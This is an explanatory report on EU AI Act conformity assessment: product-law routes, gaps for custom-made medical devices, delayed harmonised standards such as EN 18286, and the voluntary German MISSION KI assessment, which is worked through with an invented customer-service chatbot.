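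Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in a toy can be high-risk even though toy makers can avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. On a literal reading, this option means that no law *requires* a third-party assessment, so AI in a toy is never high-risk. They reject this reading because Article 43(3) sets conditions for manufacturers of high-risk products that want to use the option, and those conditions would be pointless if such products could not be high-risk.

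The final text fits their interpretation. The European Union confirmed that manufacturers of high-risk products may keep using the option, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements. If these are still missing in August 2028, a manufacturer of toys with an AI safety component will need a notified body.

Jacobs and colleagues also criticise what the borrowed procedures examine. Under the original Article 43(3), a notified body using Modules B and C would have examined the product and its AI documentation but not the manufacturer's quality management. This is a serious omission for AI, because a single inspection of the product proves little. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added quality management but dropped the examination of the AI documentation, so a manufacturer using Module H could have passed without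 anyone testing the AI itself.

Their article came out in July 2026, a week before the EU published the final regulation, and is already out of date on this point. The adopted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system as well as the documentation checks, tests and surveillance from Annex VII. This closes both gaps for lifts, toys and medical devices, at least where a notified body takes part. It remains unclear how quality management should be assessed when a manufacturer uses standards to avoid the notified body.

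Jacobs and colleagues present machinery as a partial success, because the EU's Machinery Regulation prescribes an outside assessment for machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning. This requirement still makes the AI in them high-risk, but the EU has since moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including ones on quality management and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

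The Commission's mandate covers these requirements but not the assessment procedures. According to the mapping, the maker of such a machine can choose Modules B and C together, Module G, or Module H. An assessor may therefore still be able to check the machine without checking the organisation, or the reverse, a problem that lawmakers fixed for lifts. Much will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements.

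Manufacturers in Section A can also expect changes. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. A medical device maker that plans its assessment now will have to review that plan after that date.

### A medical device for a single patient

The most serious gap that Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. For example, a doctor might prescribe software for one patient with a rare disease that uses AI to calculate doses of a drug, where a wrong dose could kill the patient.

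The software is itself a medical device, so it meets the first condition of the product route. It belongs to class III, the highest risk class for devices. If the manufacturer sold the same program to hospitals as a standard product, a notified body would have to assess it. That would make it high-risk, and Article 43(3) would apply.

But under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, custom-made devices do not need an outside assessment unless they are class III implants. The dosing program is not an implant, so it fails the second condition. It is not on the Annex III list either, so none of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. The manufacturer follows the device law's procedure for custom-made devices without outside assessment. If the AI were part of a class III implant, a notified body would have to take part and the high-risk rules would apply.

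Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction. The Digital Omnibus does not contain one. Under its new rule, AI counts as a safety component if a failure would endanger people, but this does not help because it only concerns the first condition.

The exemption makes more sense for a hand-made brace than for software trained on thousands of other patients' data. The gap is probably small for now, because a device counts as custom-made only if someone makes it for one particular patient on a written prescription. A standard program that a hospital adjusts to its own needs does not qualify. But people hope to use medical AI for personalised treatment, so the gap could grow.

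The manufacturer has a reason to do more than the law prescribes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that even a conformity assessment and a CE mark do not protect a provider from product liability. A manufacturer that skipped the checks because no one required them would be in a weak position if the dosing program harmed the patient.

### Did the EU need the extra time?

The European Union says the delay was needed mainly because the standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to run the system. Lawmakers feared that starting on time would raise companies' costs more than was justified. The record confirms that the standards and guidance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, as the newsletter datalawgy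 (2026) notes in *Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but did not release a draft until 19 May.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the Commission's proposal, Caroli considers the missing authorities a better reason for delay than the missing standards. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways, but the rules cannot work without someone to enforce them. She is right about most systems in Annex III. The vendor of the CV program could have carried out internal control in August 2026 without harmonised standards, although it would have been more work. For face recognition and toys, however, providers must use a notified body if the standards are missing.

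This is also where Vera Lúcia Raposo's criticism is strongest. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the EU has mostly given itself more time. She thinks the Act's demands on providers are excessive and would have liked lawmakers to fix its design. In her view, a single standard for healthcare, policing and education will mean little in at least some of them. Few notified bodies can assess a product under the AI Act and the relevant product law together. A provider waiting for a standard today may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives.

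Raposo's verdict that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" is too harsh on Article 43. Lawmakers settled what a notified body has to examine in products with AI, and she acknowledges that combining the assessments could simplify matters considerably on paper. As she says, it will only do so if there are enough qualified notified bodies. The record on standards so far supports her verdict. The first standard came out in October 2026, a month after her article, which leaves about a year for the rest before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

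## Choosing standards to assess against

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it does not specify how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be, or how to measure its accuracy. Standards are supposed to supply these details, but so far the Act has only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, and no common specifications.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

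The European Commission starts by sending a request to one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and the national bodies appoint the experts who write them. In February 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered as observers in the committee. These observers explain the law and point out problems but cannot vote.

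CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public comment. The national bodies later vote on the final text, and the Commission then decides whether it is good enough, using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under this checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 can hardly meet the last criterion, because the AI Act requires a standard about the company.

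If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object after that, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The citation brings the presumption of conformity, which changes what a provider has to prove. If two vendors of ranking programs handle complaints in the same way, the one that follows a cited standard can point to the relevant clause, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The other vendor has to explain why its procedure satisfies the law. The presumption covers only the articles listed in the standard's Annex ZA, a table that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act.

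### Three years for the first standard

The European Commission sent its request to the standards bodies in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the AI Act, so they started from the Commission's proposal for the law. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request to match the final Act, according to the European Parliament, but the bodies missed the new August deadline too.

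The second deadline was never realistic. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the European Commission says they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. Problems this basic take more than a few months to fix. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the board overseeing CEN-CENELEC's standards programme took two decisions that autumn meant to help JTC 21 deliver.

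Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, but the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025. The vote closed on 11 June 2026 (catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286*, 2026), and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, about a year after the draft went out for comment (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). If the other standards take as long, drafts that go out for comment in 2027 will come too late for December 2027, when the rules start to apply to hiring software.

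By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that many applications are built on. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, has seven clauses of requirements. The final wording may differ, so an assessor should work from the published standard. The right-hand column gives examples of what an assessor could ask the vendor of a ranking program to show.

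| Clause of the draft | What the provider has to do | Evidence for the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | List the AI systems covered and the legal requirements, and write a strategy for meeting them | The standard or method chosen for each legal requirement |
| 5. Management responsibility | Set a quality policy and assign responsibilities, including for approving measures against risks | Who approved the measures against discrimination |
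| 6. Planning | Set verifiable quality objectives and plan how to reach them | The objective for equal treatment and its last review |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and inform authorities and customers about faults | Proof that the team has access to someone who understands discrimination law |
| 8. Product realisation | Manage risks and data, turn legal requirements into testable features, test them and document the system | The test plan, its limits and the results |
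| 9. Operation and control | Track versions, check suppliers, control changes, monitor the system and report serious incidents | The version each employer uses, and complaints from applicants |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review the quality management system at planned intervals | What the vendor changed after the last review |

The draft defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. A company could therefore have a quality management system that meets EN 18286 and still produce a ranking program that recruiters find slow and confusing.

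Clause 8 matters most for testing. It requires the provider to write test plans that include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and to describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. The draft names neither a measure nor a minimum, so one provider might decide that its program passes if the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8, while another might settle for 0.6. An auditor can reject a plan that sets no limit and can ask why 0.6 is appropriate, but cannot cite a clause that requires 0.8.

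Clause 9 sets strict rules on suppliers. For example, a vendor that sends CVs to another company's language model must have criteria for choosing that supplier, monitor it, and keep the model under the control of its own quality management system. That will be difficult if the supplier replaces the model without notice. Clause 9 also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities: two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days after a death and 15 days in other cases.

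According to the draft's Annex ZA, EN 18286 covers the list of duties in Article 17(1), the monitoring duties in Article 72 and one sentence on technical documentation. It does not cover Article 17(2), which adapts the duties to the size of the provider. It covers risk management only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Although EN 18286 is finished, it does not explain how to build such a system and depends for that on another standard that is still unfinished.

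### What the missing standards would add

The draft's Annex B lists the other standards planned for the Act. In October 2026, the European Parliament, referring to the committee's catalogue, said they were all still under development.

| Subject | Draft | Article of the Act | What assessors cannot yet settle by a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Whether the remaining risks are acceptable |
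| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Whether the data suit the people the system will be used on |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Parts of 10 | Which groups to compare, and how |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 | Whether a recruiter can realistically overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Which errors to count, and under what conditions |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Which attacks the system has to withstand |
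| Conformity assessment | See below | 43 | What an assessor has to examine before signing |

The draft numbers the conformity assessment standard 18284, which looks like a mistake because that number belongs to the dataset standard. Searching for the conformity assessment standard by title is safer.

Some of these standards are of limited use without others. The dataset standard refers to the bias standard for Article 10's requirements on finding and correcting bias. If JTC 21 finishes only the dataset standard, a vendor can show that it collected its CVs carefully but still has no agreed way to show that they don't disadvantage women. New York's experience suggests a formula alone won't be enough either, since auditors there disagreed about which groups to include.

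Three more drafts cover narrower technical questions: logging events while a system runs (prEN ISO/IEC 24970), evaluating systems that process language (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) and evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281). The second is relevant to a program that reads CVs, and the third to face recognition. The draft of EN 18286 warns that not every standard in the programme has an Annex ZA and that the Commission will not cite all of them. A provider gets no presumption of conformity from following such a standard, however carefully.

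### Assessing a system without them

A provider must meet the Act's essential requirements even where no standard exists. Under clause 4 of the draft, it chooses an approach for each requirement, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. It can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, its own solution or a combination of these. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it must record which requirements the official documents leave open and give objective evidence that the system meets them. The draft gives the example of a fall detector maker that develops its own solution from a thorough risk assessment.

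The vendor of the ranking program can do the same. For bias, it might choose the impact ratio as its measure and 0.8 as its limit, explain why both suit the jobs in question, and attach the results. It can borrow ideas from JTC 21's drafts, but a draft can still change and has no legal effect. An assessor should check that the vendor chose the limit before it saw the results, because otherwise the vendor could set the limit just below what its program achieved.

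Common specifications, which the Commission adopts in an implementing act, are the legal fallback to harmonised standards. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to adopt them on several grounds, including that the standards bodies missed their deadline or that their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely to within a reasonable time.

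The bodies have missed two deadlines, but the Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any common specifications but would reconsider if CEN-CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act. Until then, it said, it might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

Guidance would help the vendor of the ranking program, which assesses itself anyway and mainly needs to know what to measure. It would help the provider of a face recognition system less, because that provider would still need a notified body.

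There is a reasonable case for waiting for the standards, because common specifications written in a hurry by a few officials could be worse than late standards, and providers might have to switch to the standards within a year or two anyway. But this case weakens as December 2027 approaches, since providers need time to apply whatever is published.

### Who decides what is good enough?

A provider can satisfy EN 18286 by setting itself lenient limits and documenting them well. But no single limit could suit both a ranking program and software that calculates drug doses, so a general standard on quality management is the wrong place for numerical limits. They would have to come from the companion standards or from standards for particular sectors.

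It is unclear whether those standards will contain any limits. For now, a provider can get the presumption of conformity for its quality management even though nobody has agreed how often its product may be wrong. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That is too optimistic for a quality management standard, since meeting one, such as ISO 9001, does not imply a good product.

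Setting limits also requires more than technical judgment. For example, whether an impact ratio of 0.8 is tolerable is a question about equal treatment. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman makes the general point that CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights.

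The Commission answers that it checks every standard against the Act before citing it, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. But it also says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives. Its review would probably catch a standard that ignored discrimination, but is less likely to catch one that set a debatable limit, because such a limit looks like technical content.

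The draft of EN 18286 does little to involve the people affected. One of its examples calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a recruitment system, but the clause itself says only that the provider "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor could conform without talking to a job applicant or a trade union.

Still, each vendor now sets its own limits in private. A committee that includes trade unions and consumer groups is an improvement, even if elected politicians would be a better choice for the most contentious questions.

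### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, says that large companies dominate the work of JTC 21. It classified 143 of the committee's members and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from academia and 9 per cent from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

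The Commission cites a survey that seems to show the opposite. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because some experts are classed as independent in one and as consultants in the other, or because some members did not answer the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission can't easily check either, because the platform's membership list shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

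Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and ETUC €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to take part. A large technology company can more easily pay someone to attend every meeting for years. But big companies do not run everything. The working group responsible for EN 18286 and for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

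The Commission also argues that writing these standards takes industry expertise and that companies are their main users. That is a good reason to involve companies in the writing, but it doesn't justify letting them outvote everyone else, because they will also be assessed against the standards.

A public list of members and their employers would settle much of this dispute, but JTC 21 does not publish one. Its agendas and minutes are not public either, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies and pointed to their code of conduct. The Commission later explained that the code also forbids participants to reveal who said what in certain circumstances, or whom they work for, without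 consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Commission defended keeping the drafting documents secret. It argued that the public has no special right to them, because a standard only becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sell their standards.

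The first argument is unsettled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the Court did not rule on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. But the ruling does help small vendors. The Commission has now cited EN 18286, so they should be able to request access to it instead of buying a copy.

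The commercial argument is plausible for draft texts, which people might use instead of buying the standard, but weak for a list of participants, which can't be used in place of the standard.

The Commission's best reply is that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. That allowed outsiders to read and criticise EN 18286 eight months before its approval. But they did not see the committee's discussions. If a future standard sets a limit of 0.8, a reader of the draft will not learn whether the committee had evidence for that number or chose the midpoint between two proposals.

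The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. She nevertheless asked the Commission to act on the transparency of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. Her requests are not binding, and she can address them only to the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

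In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation law (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Its aims include developing standards faster and giving smaller companies more influence (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree, so the new law will probably come too late to change how JTC 21 writes the first set of AI standards.

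## Assessing a low-risk application with the MISSION KI standard

A customer-service chatbot normally falls below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it needs no conformity assessment. A provider that wants to show its customers more than the law requires can use the MISSION KI standard, a voluntary German standard for low-risk AI that came from a government-funded project of the same name ("KI" is German for AI). The provider assesses its own system step by step and gets a report and a pass or fail result.

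### The seal that became a self-assessment

MISSION KI ran from May 2023 to December 2025. Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering (acatech) led the project, and the federal ministry in charge of digital policy funded it with €32.5 million, according to acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*. Besides developing the standard, the project worked on data exchange between industries, supported start-ups and set up centres for AI quality in Berlin and Kaiserslautern.

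In November 2023 the project announced a consortium that would develop test standards and then a voluntary "AI quality label". acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) lists six partners: the electrical engineering association VDE, which also tests and certifies products; the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS; the consulting firm PwC Germany; the TÜV AI Lab; and two AI testing specialists, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. Most of them sell testing or advice, so they stand to gain if the standard is widely adopted.

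The label was central to the plan at first. The title of a press release from one partner, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), includes the German word for "seal of quality". A year later the project was describing its goal as a voluntary "minimum standard", as shown in DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), a set of workshop slides from Germany's standards body for electrical engineering. In Berlin on 26 November 2025, the partners presented a standard and an online portal for applying it. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) promises providers a test report and does not mention a seal.

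The partners seem to have dropped the seal without announcing it. One likely reason is that a seal needs a permanent organisation to award it, monitor the companies that use it and withdraw it from those that no longer deserve it. The GS bodies do this for coffee makers, but MISSION KI had only a month left when it presented the standard. Private testing companies are now trying to provide an alternative. TÜV SÜD has a test mark for low-risk AI, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) reported in September that TÜV was planning an AI certificate.

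It is unclear who maintains the standard now. MISSION KI stopped operating in December 2025, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The OECD policy database entry *MISSION KI* (2025) still listed the project as "active" on 25 December and the responsible ministry under its old name. VDE sells help with assessments, but its service description, *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), does not name a maintainer either.

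The portal's software is open source, so anyone can keep a copy running, but somebody also has to update the criteria and decide how to interpret ambiguous ones. This upkeep matters more for AI than for coffee makers, because people keep finding new ways to attack language models, while the temperature at which a handle is too hot to touch doesn't change.

### Where the criteria come from

The most detailed public summary of the standard is *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists, so the entry is best read as the developers' own account.

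The developers started from the seven requirements in the EU expert group's ethics guidelines and ended up with six quality dimensions:

- reliability
- AI-specific cybersecurity
- data quality, protection and management
- non-discrimination
- transparency
- human oversight and control

The MISSION KI standard splits the guidelines' requirement for technical robustness and safety into its first two dimensions. It has no dimension dedicated to accountability or to societal and environmental well-being, so a buyer who cares about a chatbot's energy use will probably have to ask about it separately.

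The developers based the detailed criteria mainly on three existing catalogues. VDE SPEC 90012 is VDE's specification for describing how trustworthy an AI system is. AIC4 is a list of criteria for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The third, Fraunhofer IAIS's assessment catalogue, is meant to suit every possible AI application. MISSION KI had to turn this material into something a small company could work through on its own.

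### Describing the system

Suppose a software company with ten employees sells a service assistant to a mail-order shop for household goods. (The company, the shop and all the grades below are invented.) Customers type questions about products, deliveries and returns into a chat window. The assistant sends each question, with matching entries from the shop's product database, to another firm's language model and shows the customer the answer. Once customers log in, it can also look up their orders and book returns.

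The first step is a structured description of the use case, covering the system's purpose, main components, interfaces with other systems and the setting in which people use it. VDE also includes how the company manages data and what the system cannot do. For the assistant, the description has to mention the outside language model, the access to customers' orders and the lack of staff on duty at night.

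The company also has to decide which questions the assistant should not answer. The shop sells bleach and descaler, which can release poisonous chlorine gas when mixed. The company therefore has the assistant pass all safety questions to staff. At night, the assistant instead refers customers to the label and a poison hotline. The company writes this limit into the description.

A good description also helps show whether the system is low-risk. If the shop used the chats to rate its service staff, the system would probably fall under the AI Act's employment entry, and the MISSION KI procedure would not be enough.

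### Deciding how much each criterion matters

The protection needs analysis determines how strictly each criterion applies. VDE describes it as a risk analysis of the damage or disadvantages that could arise if the system does not work as intended. The protection need for each criterion is typically rated high, moderate or low.

Reliability always applies. The provider can exclude the other dimensions, wholly or in part, only under conditions the analysis defines. The OECD's entry gives the example of an AI that optimises electricity distribution. Non-discrimination matters little because the decisions depend on technical data, but transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators must be able to check why the system distributed the power as it did.

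The six dimensions contain 15 criteria. For the service assistant, the company might set these needs:

| Dimension | Criterion | Need | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness | Moderate | A wrong answer about returns can cost a customer money, but the shop can put it right |
| | Fallback plans and general safety | High | Questions about dangerous products must reach staff |
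| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks | High | A cleverly worded message could make the assistant reveal someone else's order |
| Data quality, protection and management | Data quality and integrity | Moderate | Outdated product data lead to wrong answers |
| | Protection of personal data | High | Orders contain names, addresses and purchases |
| | Protection of proprietary data | Low | Most of the product database is public anyway |
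| | Data access | Moderate | A few employees can read stored chats |
| Non-discrimination | Avoiding unjustified bias | Moderate | Customers who write poor German may get worse answers |
| | Accessibility and universal design | Moderate | Blind customers need a chat window that works with a screen reader |
| | Stakeholder participation | Low | Customers can phone the shop instead |
| Transparency | Traceability and documentation | Moderate | Staff need to see what the assistant promised |
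| | Explainability and interpretability | Low | Customers can check answers against the shop's terms |
| | External communication | Moderate | Customers have to know that they are talking to a machine |
| Human oversight and control | Human agency | Moderate | Customers must be able to reach a person |
| | Human supervision | Moderate | Staff have to notice a series of wrong answers and stop it |

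Someone else could reasonably disagree with some of these ratings. For example, if the shop closed its phone line, an association for blind people would have a good case for raising accessibility to high.

These choices strongly affect the result, because each need determines the grade the system has to reach. The company making them also wants the system to pass, so it should settle the needs before it grades anything, preferably with the shop.

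### Grading the protection of personal data

The grading follows the VCIO model, which breaks values down into criteria, indicators and observables. The values here are the six quality dimensions. An indicator is a specific sign that the system meets a criterion, and an observable is something an assessor can look for and grade. BMKÖS's *Leitfaden Digitale Verwaltung 2.0*, a guide to digital administration from an Austrian ministry, also has a section on the model.

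Each observable gets a grade from A (the system fulfils the requirement most strongly) to D (the system does not meet it). The standard links the grades to concrete expectations, such as which analyses the company must have carried out, which measures it must have put in place and, where relevant, whether it has explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

For the deletion of old chats, the grades could look like this:

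- **A:** The company deletes chats automatically on its own servers and has proof that the language model's supplier deletes them too.
- **B:** The company deletes chats automatically on its own servers but has no proof from the supplier.
- **C:** The company has a written rule, and an employee deletes chats by hand.
- **D:** The company has no rule.

The full assessment of the personal data criterion could then come out as follows:

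| Indicator | Observable | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see only their own orders | Protection against requests for other people's orders | 500 attempts to get at another customer's order, all unsuccessful | A |
| | Limits on the order data that the language model receives | Log of the data sent in 200 test chats | A |
| The company keeps data no longer than necessary | Deletion of old chats | Deletion log from the company's own servers, nothing from the supplier | B |
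| | Deletion at a customer's request | Three trial requests, all completed within a week | A |

### Why one B can fail the whole system

To turn these grades into a pass or fail, the company combines the observables' grades into one grade per criterion, which this example assumes is the worst of them. The company then compares that grade with the minimum for the criterion's protection need. A high need requires an A. The OECD's entry does not give the minimums for the other two levels, so the example assumes B for a moderate need and C for a low one.

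Under these rules, the protection of personal data gets a B. It needed an A, so the assistant fails, even if the other 14 criteria all get an A.

This strictness makes sense because an overall average would let the company offset a serious weakness with good grades on things that are easier to fix. For example, excellent documentation does not help customers whose addresses end up on a supplier's server.

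But the result depends heavily on how the company combines the observables' grades. If an A counts as 1 and a B as 2, the four grades in the table average 1.25, which rounds to an A, and the assistant passes on the same evidence. Anyone comparing two reports should therefore check that both companies combined their grades in the same way.

The OECD's entry also contains a second, probably older description, which still uses the name "minimum standard". In that version, the assessor compares one overall grade for each dimension with its protection need. Good grades for data quality and data access could then hide a weak grade for personal data. In the newer description, the assessor compares every criterion separately, which is clearly better.

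To pass after failing, the company can get proof of deletion from the supplier and raise the grade to an A. It can also remove the order lookup, so that the assistant no longer handles names and addresses unless customers type them in. The need might then justifiably fall to moderate, and a B would be enough.

The company can also change the need from high to moderate and leave the assistant as it is. All of these options result in a "pass", but only the first two make customers safer. A buyer should ask for the protection needs and the reasons for them, and find out whether the company changed any after grading.

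### Evidence, tests and outside help

The company should document the evidence for each grade so that someone else can verify it. The portal guides users through the assessment, stores their documents and gives them access to a collection of technical test tools.

The project had more ambitious plans for automation. In the concept presented at DKE's workshop, a standard contains its requirements in machine-readable form, a tool measures the AI system, and software compares the measured values with the required ones. A company that retrains its model could then rerun the tests with much less effort. The plan was to try this out with MISSION KI's minimum standard, but no AI system had yet been chosen for the trial.

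According to the slides, it is hard to make requirements unambiguous and measurable, and to combine automated tests with those that no tool can perform. The service assistant needs both kinds of test. Software can make 500 attempts to get at other people's orders, but a person has to read the supplier's contract and judge whether it guarantees deletion.

External validation is optional, and the assessors can be the company's own employees. If employees do the assessment, the result is what ISO/IEC calls a first-party declaration, and calling it a certificate would be misleading.

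Hiring VDE does not necessarily make the assessment independent. VDE offers its service as consulting. Its experts and the customer prepare the protection needs analysis and the quality assessment in an initial workshop, then pass the work back and forth and document the results jointly. This is probably a good way for a small company to learn the procedure, and an expert will catch mistakes that a beginner would miss. But a buyer who wants an independent check should ask for a reviewer who had no part in the work.

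The last step is the report, for which the standard includes a template. According to VDE, the report shows how far the system meets the requirements and where the company could improve it. The result applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the system, its purpose or its surroundings change significantly.

### How much a pass proves

The OECD's entry calls the outcome a "plausibility check". A pass indicates that the documented measures seem appropriate for the needs the company identified. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk.

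The 500 failed attempts to get at other people's orders justify a good grade, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, an attack of the same kind could still succeed up to 0.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times might get hold of about six orders. An attacker with a method that the testers had not thought of could do much better. The shop has to decide whether losing six orders is tolerable, and it can't do that from the A grade alone.

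Like the draft of EN 18286, the Fraunhofer catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets no numerical limits, because no single threshold suits every application. A company can still put its own figures in the report. The shop learns more from a one-line result such as "no success in 500 attempts" than from the grade.

The grades also depend on who awards them. One assessor might accept the supplier's standard contract as proof that it deletes chats and give an A, while a stricter one might insist on a deletion log and give a B. Because a high need leaves no margin, this disagreement alone would decide whether the assistant passes. New York's auditors disagreed even about who to include in a simple ratio, so assessors are very likely to disagree about written criteria like these.

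*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the Fraunhofer catalogue stresses the importance of unbiased expert assessment. The MISSION KI standard draws on that catalogue but lets a provider's own staff do the assessment, and they may be neither unbiased nor experts.

Two assessors could find out fairly easily how serious this problem is by grading the same ten systems separately and comparing their results. Neither VDE nor the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which worked on the project, reports such a comparison in its account of the work. Until someone makes one, a buyer should not give much weight to the difference between one company's A and another's B.

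### Little sign of use so far

The best-documented trials took place in medicine and healthcare. According to DFKI's *TrustifAI*, the centre tested the project's methods on five applications:

- detecting skin cancer in images
- spotting risks before intubation in medical videos
- supporting decisions about tumour treatment
- forecasting demand for ambulances
- training therapists in outpatient psychotherapy clinics

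DFKI gives no results from these trials. The choice of applications is odd for a low-risk standard, since software that detects skin cancer may well count as high-risk under the AI Act. DFKI describes its own methods as particularly relevant to high-risk applications. Trials like these can show whether the criteria make sense to specialists, but not whether a company with ten employees can assess a chatbot without help, or how many days that would take.

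The use-case section of the OECD's catalogue entry is empty. This is weak evidence of how much the standard is used, because the catalogue relies on users to submit their experience and VDE's customers may prefer to keep their reports private. Still, the standard's supporters have good reason to publicise a success, and one published assessment with its needs, grades and evidence would be very useful to the next company.

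### Does a buyer have a reason to ask for it?

No law requires the mail-order shop to ask for a MISSION KI report. VDE argues that a report can help a provider in talks with investors and customers. It also argues that start-ups and small firms can use a report in tenders to show their quality measures, but it does not name a tender that has asked for one. VDE also expects uniform criteria to help public authorities compare AI products.

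Letting companies set their own protection needs weakens the argument about comparison, because one company may pass with a B while another fails with the same grade. A public authority could solve this by setting the needs itself in the tender. Every bidder would then have to reach the same grades, and the authority could ask for the evidence behind the most important ones. This requires no seal and may be the most promising use of the standard.

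Public buyers can also use contracts. The European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025) offers model clauses for buying AI that is not high-risk, although it is a working document and not the Commission's official position. A contract gives the buyer something to enforce if the system turns out badly. It can also build on a test report, which gives the buyer evidence before signing, by requiring the provider to keep the system at the reported grades.

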